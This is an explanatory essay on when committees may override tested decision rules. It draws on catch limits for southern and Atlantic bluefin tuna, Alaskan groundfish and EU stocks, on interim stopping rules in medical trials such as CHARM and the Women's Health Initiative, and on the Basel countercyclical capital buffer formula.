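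These data matter because fleets catch most southern bluefin tuna before the fish mature. Tuna enter the longline CPUE index at about age four and take many more years to reach full reproductive output. Preece and colleagues warn that without an index of young fish, a run of poor year classes might go unnoticed until it began to reduce the spawning stock 10 to 15 years later. An earlier break in the aerial survey, in the late 1990s, coincided with very low numbers of young fish between 1999 and 2002, and the missing data made it harder to estimate how weak those year classes were.

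The procedure can tolerate an occasional gap because it averages five years of tagging results, giving more weight to years with more matches and none to a missing year. In 2020 the scientists cancelled the fieldwork because of the pandemic and poor fishing. In their 2025 evaluation, Preece and colleagues classed this gap as exceptional but of low severity.

The 2024 budget decision was different because it changed the planned programme. The reduced plan would provide no estimate of two-year-olds for 2026. The simulations had assumed tagging every year, so they could not show how well the procedure would perform if the commission regularly skipped years to save money. Tagging every other year would leave only two or three results in each five-year average, and if one of those surveys failed, there could be only one. If each year's result has an independent error of 25%, the average has an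 error of 11% with five results, 18% with two and 25% with one.

A gap in one data source can also make other indicators harder to interpret. The two-year-olds that the scientists failed to tag in 2020 were four years old in 2022, when CPUE was very high. A tagging estimate could have helped show whether there really were so many of them. Because the procedure's data sources serve as checks on one another, losing one can leave the committee unable to settle a later disagreement.

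In August 2025 the scientific committee declared the change to the programme an exceptional circumstance. CCSBT reports that the committee still confirmed the TAC of 20,647 tonnes for 2026 and recommended 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. The increase of 3,000 tonnes was the largest the procedure allows. The committee also called for the programme's return and long-term funding. If the commission refused, the scientists would have to test the procedure with less tagging, which would be difficult in 2026 because they were changing software. They had already scheduled a full review of the procedure for 2027.

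Leaving the TAC unchanged was reasonable at that point. The calculation used tagging results from 2019 to 2023, collected before the funding cut, and a smaller catch would not have replaced the data missing in later years. In October 2025 the commission addressed the cause of the missing data by restoring full funding, though only for 2026, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern* (2025).

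The increase would have been harder to defend if the cut had become permanent. Preece and colleagues explain that when data become less certain, scientists who retune a procedure to the same level of risk almost always have to reduce its average TAC. A commission that cuts monitoring and keeps the old formula avoids that reduction and saves money, but it exposes fish stocks to more risk. One remedy would be to lower the TAC automatically when planned data are missing for too long, as the whaling procedure does when surveys stop. Members would then know in advance how much catch they would lose by cutting research.

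### When the exception is good news

The other problem in 2025 was the high CPUE for 2024. Takahashi and Itoh found it just inside the 95% interval and saw no evidence for an exception. Preece and colleagues considered the same value to be "as, or on the edge of, an exceptional circumstance". Both papers recommended keeping the rule's TAC, so their disagreement mattered less than it would have if a value outside the interval automatically changed the catch.

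A year later the scientists declared an exception because of the high CPUE for 2025. CCSBT explains that, because the CPUE trend was positive, they judged the risks to the stock to be low and kept their advice of 23,647 tonnes. CCSBT reports that the commission adopted that TAC for 2027 to 2029 at its 2026 meeting.

The positive trend is reassuring only if the index is roughly right. If the stock has grown faster than the operating models predicted, it can support a larger catch. But the index may be inflated, partly because its statistical model fills in catch rates for squares where nobody fished. In that case the stock may be no larger than expected, and the rule is raising the TAC because of an error that also makes the risk seem lower.

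In their 2025 paper, Preece and colleagues rated the likely effect on the stock as low, since the data suggested that the stock was growing. They rated the effect on the recommended TAC as high, because CPUE was the main reason for the increase, and they called for further review of the high CPUE values. A committee that considers only the effect on the stock when it assesses severity will treat almost any favourable error as harmless.

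The 2025 value could not have inflated the TAC, because the scientists had already run the rule with data up to 2024. But it was evidence about the earlier values. If the models are right and errors are independent between years, the chance that two results in a row fall in the top 2.5% of their ranges is about 1 in 1,600. The two very high results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not show whether the stock has grown unusually fast or a fault in the method has persisted and the index is still too high.

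For the 2012 decision, the scientists relied on simulations of what would happen if the bad news was true, but for a suspiciously good result they need to know what would happen if it was false. They could simulate a stock that grows as originally expected while its CPUE index is too high, to see how much damage the procedure does before the other data correct it.

A quicker check is to rerun the rule with the doubtful values reduced. If the scientists lowered the CPUE values for 2022 to 2024 by 20% and the rule still produced the maximum increase, the doubt about those values would make no difference to the TAC. If the result fell to 21,500 tonnes, 2,147 tonnes of the recommended catch would depend on them. The limit of 3,000 tonnes makes this check especially important, because a rule that has reached its maximum gives the same TAC whether the data barely justify the increase or would support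 a much larger one.

### Support from the 2026 assessment

A full stock assessment in 2026 seemed to support the increase. CCSBT puts the stock's total reproductive output, which gives more weight to older fish because they produce more young, at 28% of its initial level, compared with 23% in the 2023 assessment. CCSBT's target was a 50% chance of exceeding 30% by 2035, and it says the latest projections meet that target by 2028.

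The assessment is only partly independent of CPUE, because the scientists use the Japanese index in both the assessment and the rule. If the index is too high, it can raise both the estimated stock and the TAC. Suppose, for illustration, that CPUE has a third of the weight in the assessment and that the other data alone imply growth of 15% since 2023. Without CPUE, the stock estimate would be about 26.5% of the initial level instead of 28%. The stock would still have grown, but about 30% of the apparent increase would come from the disputed index.

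The genetic data provide more independent support because they do not depend on where longliners choose to fish. They matched the operating models' predictions in 2025, which makes a hidden decline less likely. But the match is also a sign that the stock is growing about as fast as expected, so it gives less support to the much faster growth that CPUE implies. The scientists could measure how much the CPUE index affects the assessment by repeating it without the latest CPUE values, much as the northern cod panel did when it left out early years of catch rates.

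The difference between 23% and 28% also doesn't directly measure growth, because the two figures come from separate assessments, and the scientists had planned to use new software for the second. Some of the change could come from new data or methods that altered the estimate for past years. A fairer comparison would use the 2026 model's estimates for both 2023 and 2026.

It is unclear how precise the new estimate is because CCSBT's summary has two definitions of its range, 21% to 37%. In the text, the range is defined as a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value. In a note to the table, the same numbers are given as the 10th and 90th percentiles, which would make it an 80% interval. The lower end of the range for fishing mortality also differs, from 28% of a reference level in the text to 38% in the table, so the summary probably contains at least one copying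 error.

The chance that the stock is still below the 2023 estimate of 23% is about 9% if the range is a 95% interval and 19% if it is an 80% interval. These figures assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the three numbers well. Until the commission corrects the summary, a cautious reader should assume the larger uncertainty and treat the range as an 80% interval.

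The central estimate of fishing mortality is 55% of the level that would produce the maximum sustainable yield, which leaves some room for error. Reported catches in 2025 were 18,891 tonnes, so catching the whole new TAC would increase catches by about 25%. If fishing mortality rose in proportion, it would reach 69% of that level. If the stock were also a quarter smaller than estimated, fishing mortality would reach about 92%.

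At the upper end of the range, current fishing mortality is 81% of the reference level, and the same increase in catches would raise it to 101%. The chance that current fishing mortality is at or above 81% of the reference level is 2.5% if the range is a 95% interval, but 10% if it runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. These rough calculations assume that the stock stays the same size and that the fleets keep catching fish of the same ages. They also use results that depend partly on CPUE.

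Keeping the rule's TAC is therefore defensible, but low fishing mortality, catches below the limit and genetic evidence of growth are better reasons for it than the positive CPUE trend. The procedure also limits the increase to 3,000 tonnes and recalculates the TAC after three years, so it can correct part of an error if the other data remain good. Much of the case for the increase therefore depends on continued funding for tagging.

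### Partial reductions in Alaska

The tuna scientists had to choose between the full increase and an override large enough not to count as tinkering. Scientists who advise on Alaska's federal groundfish fisheries have more options. A harvest control rule sets the maximum permissible catch for each stock, and the scientists can recommend any catch up to that limit.

Martin Dorn and Stephani Zador's *A risk table to address concerns external to stock assessments when developing fisheries harvest recommendations* (2020) describes how stock assessment scientists organise their reasons for reducing a harvest recommendation. They rate their concerns about the assessment, the stock's population dynamics and the ecosystem, and later versions of the table add fishery performance. The original scale ran from normal to extreme concern. Scores are not tied to fixed percentage cuts, so the scientists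 still have to justify the size of any reduction.

Alaskan sablefish posed a similar problem to the tuna. In 2018 the rule would have allowed a catch of about 28,000 tonnes for the next year, largely because the assessment scientists estimated that an extraordinary number of fish had hatched in 2014. They thought this estimate too uncertain to support such a large increase, so they recommended keeping the limit at about 15,000 tonnes, 45% below the rule's maximum.

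With a similar approach to the tuna, the scientists could have recommended half the increase, or 22,147 tonnes, which is 6.3% below the rule's TAC. The tuna metarules would not allow this if x were 10, because the TAC would then have to be about 21,280 tonnes or less. A partial reduction suits evidence that is worrying but inconclusive, because the committee can respond to a doubt without treating it as an emergency.

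The drawback is that scientists can argue about the size of a reduction every year. They may also count the same uncertainty twice if the rule already sets a lower catch because of it. Allowing the risk table only to lower the catch limits the damage to the stock, because members who want a larger catch cannot use the table to exceed the maximum. But if the scientists are too cautious, nothing in the table corrects for the catch that fishers lose. The method therefore needs regular comparisons of past reductions with later estimates of the same stocks, to check whether the concerns behind the reductions were real.

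## Who may override, and how overrides are abused

Some commissions, unlike Alaska's scientists, can raise a catch limit as well as lower it. To guard against pressure from the fleets, these commissions usually have scientists judge whether an exception exists, and the member governments then decide together what to do about it. This prevents a government that dislikes a catch limit from declaring an exception to escape it.

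### The division of labour in ICCAT's bluefin measure

ICCAT (2023) wrote this division into its management procedure for Atlantic bluefin tuna. Every three years the procedure produces two total allowable catches (TACs), one for the western Atlantic and one for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. It averages five abundance indices for each area and sets the TAC in proportion to the result, with a smaller share when abundance is very low. The scientific committee runs the procedure and checks every year for exceptional circumstances. The commission "shall then adopt the TACs" unless the scientists identify such circumstances and they call for other action.

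The commission therefore may not declare an exception itself, and it may not choose a different TAC without an exception. The scientists may not set a TAC, but if they find that an exception makes the procedure's output inadvisable, they give the commission options. These can include keeping the output, cutting it by various percentages or raising it, and the governments choose among them.

The measure also cuts the TAC for an area by 10% the next year if the scientists report a decline that calls for action and the commission cannot agree on any. Members can no longer prevent a cut by refusing to agree, but they can still limit it, because a country that expects a proposal for a 30% cut does better by holding out for the automatic 10%.

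The measure has no clause for a deadlock among the scientists. Read literally, it keeps the procedure's output in place unless they identify an exception, so the output stands if they cannot agree on one.

### The 2025 bluefin decision

In 2025 the scientists ran the procedure for the second time, to set TACs for 2026 to 2028. They also had a new genetic estimate of the western stock, based on how often close relatives turn up among sampled fish. ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* calls it a breakthrough. When the scientists refitted their operating models to it, their median estimate of the western stock's size in 2016 rose from about 0.7 to about 1.0 times the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

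They could not agree on whether this was an exceptional circumstance. ICCAT (2025) set out both arguments in a briefing to the commission. One side relied on the protocol's wording, which requires evidence that the stock is in a state "not previously considered to be plausible", whereas the new biomass estimates were within the range the modellers had tested. The other side argued that the genetic evidence changed how the models should be fitted and how well the procedure would meet its objectives.

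Both sides had a point. The tested range covers the stock sizes the modellers included, but their choice of procedure also depended on how likely they thought each size was. New evidence can change those likelihoods and make the original tuning wrong, even if it gives no reason to change the range.

The scientists gave the commission two sets of TACs, one from the adopted procedure and one from a version retuned to the genetic estimate.

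| | East (tonnes) | West (tonnes) | Both areas (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC for 2023 to 2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 | 43,296 |
| Adopted procedure | 48,403 (+19.3%) | 2,568 (−5.8%) | 50,971 |
| Retuned procedure | 45,191 (+11.4%) | 2,963 (+8.7%) | 48,154 |
| Commission's decision | 48,403 (+19.3%) | 3,081.6 (+13.0%) | 51,484.6 |

The commission followed the procedure in the east but departed from it in the west, where it set a TAC at exactly 120% of the procedure's output and 4% above the retuned figure.

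Some scientists had argued for an exception, but the commission did not use the exception clause. ICCAT (2025), the new plan for the western fishery, notes the lack of consensus and acknowledges that the procedure's total allowable catch (TAC) "shall be used" when nobody has confirmed an exception. It gives that TAC as 2,568 tonnes but sets a TAC of 3,081.6 tonnes.

The plan justifies the difference with a clause in the 2023 measure that treats a catch 20% or more above the procedure's TAC as a sign of exceptional circumstances. The commission reasoned that a catch of up to 120% of that TAC was therefore acceptable, and set its own TAC at 120%. But the clause is meant to flag catches that overshoot the TAC, and it does not raise the TAC itself. A footnote to the 2023 measure warns that smaller excesses still carry the usual risks of exceeding a TAC.

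The commission's new TAC also used up the whole tolerance. Fleets that caught exactly that amount would have met the old criterion of "20% or more". The 2025 plan avoids this by counting only a catch above 3,081.6 tonnes as exceptional. But it also lets the larger quota holders carry forward unused quota worth up to 10% of their allocation, so fleets could exceed that figure without breaking any rule.

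In its newsletter, ICCAT (2026) described both increases as "based on the current management procedure". That is accurate for the east, but following the procedure in the west would have meant a cut.

The western decision is closer to ignoring the rule than to overriding it. The commission had grounds for an open override, because the genetic estimate was new, the scientists had examined it, and the retuned procedure supported 2,963 tonnes. But the same retuning would have lowered the eastern TAC by 3,212 tonnes. The commission kept the original calculation in the east and exceeded it in the west, which produced a higher combined TAC than either the original or the retuned calculation allowed.

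Reopening the number also brought back the bargaining that the procedure was supposed to end. The trade publication World Fishing reports that last-minute negotiations, driven largely by a European Union proposal, settled the eastern TAC. According to ISSF's *Mixed Results at ICCAT 2025* (2025), the time members spent on bluefin quotas limited progress on other reforms. Europêche, which represents European fishing companies, made a similar complaint, although it welcomed the stock's good health.

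### What the spent tolerance was for

In early 2026, a dispute showed why a margin between the TAC and the alarm is useful. The United States told ICCAT that it would keep reporting its recreational catch of western bluefin but would no longer count it against its quota of 1,572 tonnes. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches of western Atlantic* (2026) includes objections from Canada, the European Union and Japan, which all pointed out that the procedure's designers had counted all fishing deaths, including those from recreational fishing.

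Japan put the American recreational catch at 451 tonnes in 2024. If fleets caught the full TAC and American anglers took another 451 tonnes, the total would be about 3,533 tonnes, 38% above the procedure's output. With a TAC of 2,568 tonnes, the same recreational catch would have brought the total to 3,019 tonnes, 18% above the output and within the old tolerance.

The European Union wrote that ICCAT had already "stretched the scientific advice to the maximum" in the west. The EU had accepted the higher TAC but insisted that any catch beyond it would trigger the exception protocol. The chair of the bluefin panel and ICCAT's secretariat also disagreed with the American reading, but neither has the authority to interpret the commission's measures. Canada expected the matter to go to the Compliance Committee, where members review one another's catches. A procedure that protects only the size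 of a TAC therefore does not prevent a country from changing what the TAC covers, because the country can do so without asking anyone to change the number.

The higher TAC may still do the western stock little harm. ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting of the Bluefin Tuna Species* (2026) gives preliminary results from scientists' July 2026 status check. Fishing mortality in the west in 2024 was 69% of the reference level, with a 95% interval of 60% to 79%. Fleets caught 2,961 tonnes that year. If mortality rises in proportion to the catch, a catch of 3,081.6 tonnes would bring it to about 72% of the reference level, and 3,533 tonnes to about 82%.

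These numbers are a better defence of the western TAC than the one in the plan, but they came eight months after the decision. They also describe fishing in the western area, where many of the fish come from the eastern stock, so good results for the area could hide heavier fishing on the western stock itself. The scientists did not consider their biomass estimates reliable enough to judge whether either stock was depleted.

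### Ministers and judges

National governments exceed scientific advice too. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that ministers set about seven in ten of the European Union's catch limits for 2001 to 2015 above the advice they had received, and the excess averaged about 20%. Not all of these were overrides in the strict sense, because much of the advice did not come from a tested procedure. But honest disagreement about the size of a stock should produce limits below the advice about as often as above it. An excess that lasts for 15 years is hard to explain without pressure from the fishing fleets.

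Courts can limit this discretion. By 2017, South Africa's stock of west coast rock lobster was at roughly 2% of its unfished level. Scientists advised a total allowable catch of 790 tonnes for the 2017/18 season, but the fisheries department kept it at 1,924 tonnes. The conservation group WWF South Africa challenged the decision. In September 2018 the Western Cape High Court ruled it unlawful because it conflicted with the constitutional protection of the environment and with laws that require officials to use marine resources sustainably.

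A judge can reach such a conclusion without knowing the right catch, by asking only whether officials had a rational basis, compatible with their legal duties, for choosing a figure more than twice as high as the advice. The ruling came too late to protect most of that season's lobsters, so it is mainly useful as a warning to later decision makers. Butterworth had reported in the 2000s that South African officials changed a procedure's recommendation only on scientific grounds. A commission cannot assume that officials with such a good record will keep to it when the procedure recommends a severe cut.

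### Signs of abuse and their safeguards

A committee can choose a sensible catch for a bad reason, so a single override seldom shows whether it is abusing its power, and patterns across overrides are more informative.

| Sign of abuse | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Departures mostly in one direction | Northeast Arctic cod TACs above the advice in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2013 | Public record of the size and direction of every departure |
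| Reasons found after the result | The catch tolerance cited for western bluefin | Ruling on the exception before anyone calculates its effect on quotas |
| New evidence admitted only when it helps | The genetic estimate's implications for eastern bluefin set aside | Independent review, with the result applied to every affected stock |
| Monitoring cut back | Reduced gene-tagging of southern bluefin tuna | Automatic reduction in the TAC while planned data are missing |

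A record of departures needs enough entries to be useful. If a commission were equally likely to go above or below the rule, three departures would all go the same way one time in four, and six would do so one time in 32. A commission that keeps a single record for all its stocks will reach six much sooner. Departures that all go the same way may also reflect the rules, since a system like Alaska's permits only cuts.

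Changes to a procedure's limits belong in the same record as overrides. The Joint IATTC and WCPFC-NC Working Group, which brings together two Pacific tuna commissions, recommended a procedure for Pacific bluefin that temporarily raised its cap on changes to the total allowable catch in 2027 and 2028. The Pew Charitable Trusts supported the procedure but asked members not to make further ad hoc changes, and to accept cuts when the procedure calls for them. If members loosened the cap to allow an increase but enforced it to limit a cut, they would bias catch limits upwards without formally overriding the procedure.

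In 2025 ICCAT's governments received an unresolved question about an exception, along with the quotas that each answer would produce. The scientific committee could instead rule on the exception before running the retuned procedure. This would reduce the temptation to choose an answer for its quota but not remove it, because experts can often guess the direction of the effect. The committee would also need a way to settle the question if it can't reach consensus, such as letting outside reviewers whom no fishing country appoints decide.

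ICCAT handled disputed evidence better in a case about sharks. In November 2026 the United States proposed relaxing a ban on keeping shortfin mako caught in the North Atlantic. dpa-AFX's *Haischutzkonferenz* reports that it wanted to raise the permitted deaths from 250 to 1,400 tonnes a year, citing new, contested calculations that females mature at 8 years, not 16. It withdrew the proposal for now, and a review of the calculations should be ready at the end of 2027. Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules, maintains shortfin mako retention* (2026) adds that a new population assessment was more encouraging than earlier ones but still very uncertain.

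Waiting was the right choice there. If the new calculations are correct, fleets lose some catch for a year or more, but acting on a mistake could set back a slow-growing species for much longer. A commission should act sooner on evidence of danger. The same reviewers should examine both kinds of evidence, but the commission can reasonably lower the catch in response to a warning while they do so.

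Cuts to monitoring are the easiest abuse to miss because they can look like ordinary savings. The bluefin procedure averages whichever indices have a value for the year, so it always produces a total allowable catch. The protocol treats the data as insufficient only if three of the ten indices are missing in one year, or two are missing for two years running. One index, from traps in Morocco and Portugal, had no usable values for 2023 and 2024 because the fishery had changed how it operated. If a second index had also been missing in those two years, the data would have counted as insufficient.

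Other missing data have no effect on the TAC. During the 2026 status check, the scientists had no size data for 2022 to 2024 from Spain, one of the largest harvesters, and warned that such gaps weaken their advice. The procedure uses only abundance indices, so the gap did not reduce anyone's quota. The gap may well have been an administrative failure, so a penalty for missing data should not depend on proving a motive. ICCAT may be moving toward such a penalty for sharks. A compliance review in 2026 found widespread failures to report catches and discards, and Down To Earth reports that countries could lose the right to keep the sharks they catch.

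A body that needs to save money can test how a cut in monitoring would affect its decision rule before making the cut. In April 2025, ICCAT's scientists reviewed a study of how less frequent aerial surveys would affect the bluefin procedure (ICCAT, 2025).

### The case for political discretion

Governments have a serious argument for making the final decision. Scientists can estimate the risk that a catch poses to a stock, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk is worth a season's wages. Voters can dismiss a minister who gets this wrong. *The Log*, an American boating and fishing newspaper, presented the western bluefin increase in these terms, expecting it to bring relief to fishermen after years of restrictive limits (*U.S. Wins Historic Bluefin Tuna Quota Increase at ICCAT Meeting*, 2025).

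The argument is strongest when governments choose what a procedure should achieve. ICCAT's members did this for bluefin when they asked for at least a 60% chance that each stock would be neither overfished nor subject to overfishing, and at most a 15% chance that it would fall below a danger level. To keep catches stable, they also limited changes in the TAC to a 20% increase or a 35% decrease. The procedure therefore already took account of fishing communities' need for a steady income. The cut it prescribed for the west in 2025 was 158 tonnes, or 5.8%, far less than the 35% the governments had agreed to accept.

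Limits agreed in advance can still allow catches to increase. In November 2026 ICCAT raised the total allowable catch for North Atlantic albacore from 47,251 to 50,000 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. That is the most its management plan allows, according to Orain's *Eusko Jaurlaritzak positibotzat jo du ICCATek adostutako hegaluzearen eta atun mojaren kuoten* (2026). The Basque government, whose fleet had caught almost 60% of Spain's albacore quota in the previous season, welcomed the stability this would give the industry.

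Some hardships will be ones the rule's designers did not foresee. A port may lose its only processing plant in the same year that the rule prescribes a deep cut. The government can often help without raising the total catch, by giving the port money or a larger share of the quota. If it decides that only a higher total catch will help, it should call the decision an override, publish the scientists' estimate of the added risk and set a date for returning to the rule's TAC. Voters cannot hold a minister accountable for exceeding the rule if the announcement implies that the minister followed it.

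## How medical trial committees and bank regulators handle the same decision

When a minister allows more fishing than scientists advise, the decision is at least public. Committees that monitor medical trials work in secret, and almost nobody else knows how the treatments compare until the trial ends. Bank regulators publish the figure their rule produces, but they may choose a different one without having to show that anything exceptional has happened.

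### The data monitoring committee

In many drug trials, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment), and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A trial can last for years, and the drug may be saving or killing patients well before the planned end. A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who compare the treatment groups during the trial and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed such committees in 1967 because they doubted that people closely involved in a trial could judge its early results objectively.

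The latest official advice is the US Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The agency still listed it as a draft in July 2026, so its 2006 guidance remains the final version. Under the draft, members should have no financial tie to the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) apart from their pay for committee work, and people with well-known strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. The committee works under a written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient enrols.

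The sponsor may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and dropouts. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. Most often the committee recommends that the trial continue as designed. The sponsor makes the final decision.

Keeping interim results secret prevents them from influencing how doctors and sponsors run the trial. It also lets the sponsor change the trial without suspicion that early results prompted the change. If another study reports a dangerous side effect, the FDA wants the sponsor or the trial's steering committee to propose any protocol change, because neither has seen the interim results. ICCAT's governments had no such protection in 2025, when they chose a bluefin catch knowing what quotas each option would produce.

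### Why repeated looks need a boundary

An *interim look* is an analysis of a trial's data before the trial is finished. By convention, researchers call a difference between the groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they apply that threshold at each of five looks, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of showing a significant benefit or harm at least once. With five independent indicators, the chance of at least one false result would be 23%. It is lower in a trial because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to be similar.

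To see where the 14% comes from, suppose that the same amount of new data arrives before each look. If the drug does nothing, each batch contributes an independent random number X from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test statistic at look k is

z = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ) / √k,

and the result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The correlation between look j and a later look k is √(j/k), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. The chance of at least one significant result rises from 5% after one look to 8% after two, 11% after three, 13% after four and 14% after five.

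A *stopping boundary* is a stricter limit for each look that brings the overall chance of a false positive back to 5%. Two common ones are the Pocock boundary, which requires a z of 2.41 at all five looks, and the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which starts at 4.56 and falls to 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is therefore very hard to cross early, but its final limit is only slightly stricter than the limit for a single look.

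In a trial with two equal groups, z is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of all deaths so far. The table gives the smallest difference that would cross each limit if 40 patients died between looks.

| Look | Deaths so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | 22 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
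| 4 | 160 | 26 | 32 | 30 |
| 5 | 200 | 28 | 36 | 30 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary amounts to a difference of 30 deaths between the two groups at every look. At the first look, that means 5 deaths on the drug against 35 in the control group, an 86% reduction that would be extraordinary. At the last look, it means 85 against 115, a believable reduction of 26%. Early estimates are unstable, and a trial that stops on an early high point will usually exaggerate the benefit.

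### Why a crossed boundary doesn't settle the matter

The boundary addresses only whether chance could explain the difference in one outcome. Before committees and sponsors stop a trial for benefit, the FDA asks them to consider side effects, how long the benefit lasts and which patients receive it. *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*, from the trial software company Cytel, quotes a similar point from the 2006 guidance about cases in which strong evidence has crossed a boundary but new safety concerns leave the balance of benefit and risk unsettled. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that the FDA's 2019 guidance on trials that change their design in planned ways also lets committees depart from the planned algorithm.

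The FDA usually expects less proof of harm than of benefit before a trial stops early. This resembles the tuna metarules, which leave more room to cut the catch than to raise it. But if a drug seems to be working, the FDA says a committee may need to continue the trial despite a worrying trend in a side effect, so that it can measure the side effect precisely enough to weigh it against the benefit.

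A trial committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the comparison between groups, a limit on discretion that fisheries procedures often lack. The committee can recommend stopping or continuing, or carry out a change the plan already provides for, but it can't choose a new main outcome that looks better.

### CHARM: continuing past the boundary

Between March 1999 and March 2003, the CHARM programme compared the drug candesartan with a placebo in people with chronic heart failure. An interim result in favour of candesartan crossed the stopping boundary, but the committee let the programme continue.

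*Pharmacogenomic study of heart failure and candesartan response from the CHARM programme* describes CHARM's three parallel trials. CHARM-Alternative and CHARM-Added enrolled people whose hearts pumped weakly. Patients in CHARM-Alternative could not tolerate ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment, while those in CHARM-Added were already taking one. CHARM-Preserved enrolled people whose hearts still pumped out more than 40% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. Stopping early would have left less evidence on whether all three groups benefited.

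The benefit of candesartan varied across the CHARM trials. *Cardiovascular Risk Reduction with Renin-Angiotensin Aldosterone System Blockade* reports that in CHARM-Alternative, 33% of patients on candesartan died of cardiovascular causes or were admitted to hospital with heart failure, compared with 40% on placebo. Candesartan also reduced this combined outcome in CHARM-Added. In CHARM-Preserved, there were 170 cardiovascular deaths in each group. *Microvascular Dysfunction in Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* reports that fewer patients in that trial were admitted to hospital with heart failure on candesartan (230) than on placebo (279).

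These results support the decision to continue, because doctors learned that the drug did not reduce cardiovascular deaths in one large group of patients. But continuing the trial harmed patients on placebo. CHARM-Alternative had 2,028 patients, so a difference of 7 percentage points means about 70 more people had a bad outcome on placebo than on candesartan. Only some of those outcomes came after the trial crossed the boundary, but a committee that continues a successful trial has to accept that more patients on placebo will have bad outcomes.

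### The Women's Health Initiative: stopping short of it

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormones prevent disease in women after the menopause. One of its trials gave either a placebo or oestrogen alone to 10,739 women aged 50 to 79 who had had a hysterectomy (surgery to remove the womb). Another gave either a placebo or oestrogen with progestin (another hormone) to 16,608 women who had not had a hysterectomy. According to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, the main outcome for benefit was coronary heart disease and the main outcome for harm was breast cancer.

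The monitoring board had already taken a step short of stopping in 2000 and 2001, when it recommended telling participants that protection against heart disease now looked unlikely. The research continued because the overall balance of risks remained uncertain. In July 2002 the board applied its rule to the sister trial, which stopped on the board's recommendation. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* reports that the breast cancer comparison had exceeded its limit and that a combined index showed more harm than benefit.

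In the oestrogen-alone trial, no boundary had been crossed, and the board's members disagreed about whether to continue. The NIH, as sponsor, stopped the trial in 2004. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* gives the NIH's reasons as a higher risk of stroke and no protection for the heart. By then the women had been in the trial for 6.8 years on average, about four-fifths of the planned time.

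*A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that women on oestrogen had strokes at 1.35 times the rate of women on placebo, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.70. That corresponds to a z of about 2.5. If oestrogen had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance roughly 1 time in 90. The interval is not adjusted for repeated looks at the data or for the number of outcomes, both of which make a false alarm more likely.

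Stopping the trial required less certainty than claiming a benefit would have. The women were taking oestrogen to prevent disease, and the main benefit they hoped for had not appeared, so a fairly likely increase in strokes made continued treatment hard to justify. Someone outside the board also needs the authority to decide when its members are divided, since this trial would otherwise have continued by default.

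*Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer* reports that successive follow-ups found fewer cases of invasive breast cancer among women who had taken oestrogen alone, the opposite of what the planners had feared. But *Updates in Hormone Replacement Therapy for Survivors of Gynecologic Cancers* reports that data presented in 2024 showed more ovarian cancer and more deaths from it. The NIH acted on strokes in 2004 and could not have known about either finding, so neither shows that its decision was wrong.

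The main loss from stopping the trial was probably knowledge about younger women. Women in their fifties made up 31% of the participants, and researchers still debate whether hormones carry different risks for women who start soon after menopause. Continuing might not have settled this, because half the women had taken at least 80% of their pills for no more than 3.5 years. The remaining years would have added less evidence than if the women had kept taking their pills.

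### The countercyclical capital buffer

Bank regulators face a slower version of the problem. A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators require banks to hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, they added a *countercyclical capital buffer*, an extra requirement that they raise when lending grows dangerously fast and remove when financial trouble starts, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

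The rule for setting it appears in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), from the body that agrees international banking standards. An authority divides all credit to households and businesses by the country's yearly output (GDP), then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio. The result is the credit gap, in percentage points. The guide for the buffer, as a share of risk-weighted assets, is

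- 0% if the gap is 2 or less;
- 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8 if the gap is between 2 and 10;
- 2.5% if the gap is 10 or more.

If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide gives a buffer of 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets in that country would need €2.5 billion more capital. The formula has the same shape as many harvest control rules.

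The trend comes from a statistical filter that balances two aims, staying close to the actual ratio and bending as little as possible. If y is the ratio and g the trend, the filter finds the values of g that minimise

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]².

A larger λ makes the trend smoother. Economists commonly use 1,600 for quarterly data on ordinary business cycles, but the Basel Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer. Each quarter's calculation uses only data available at the time.

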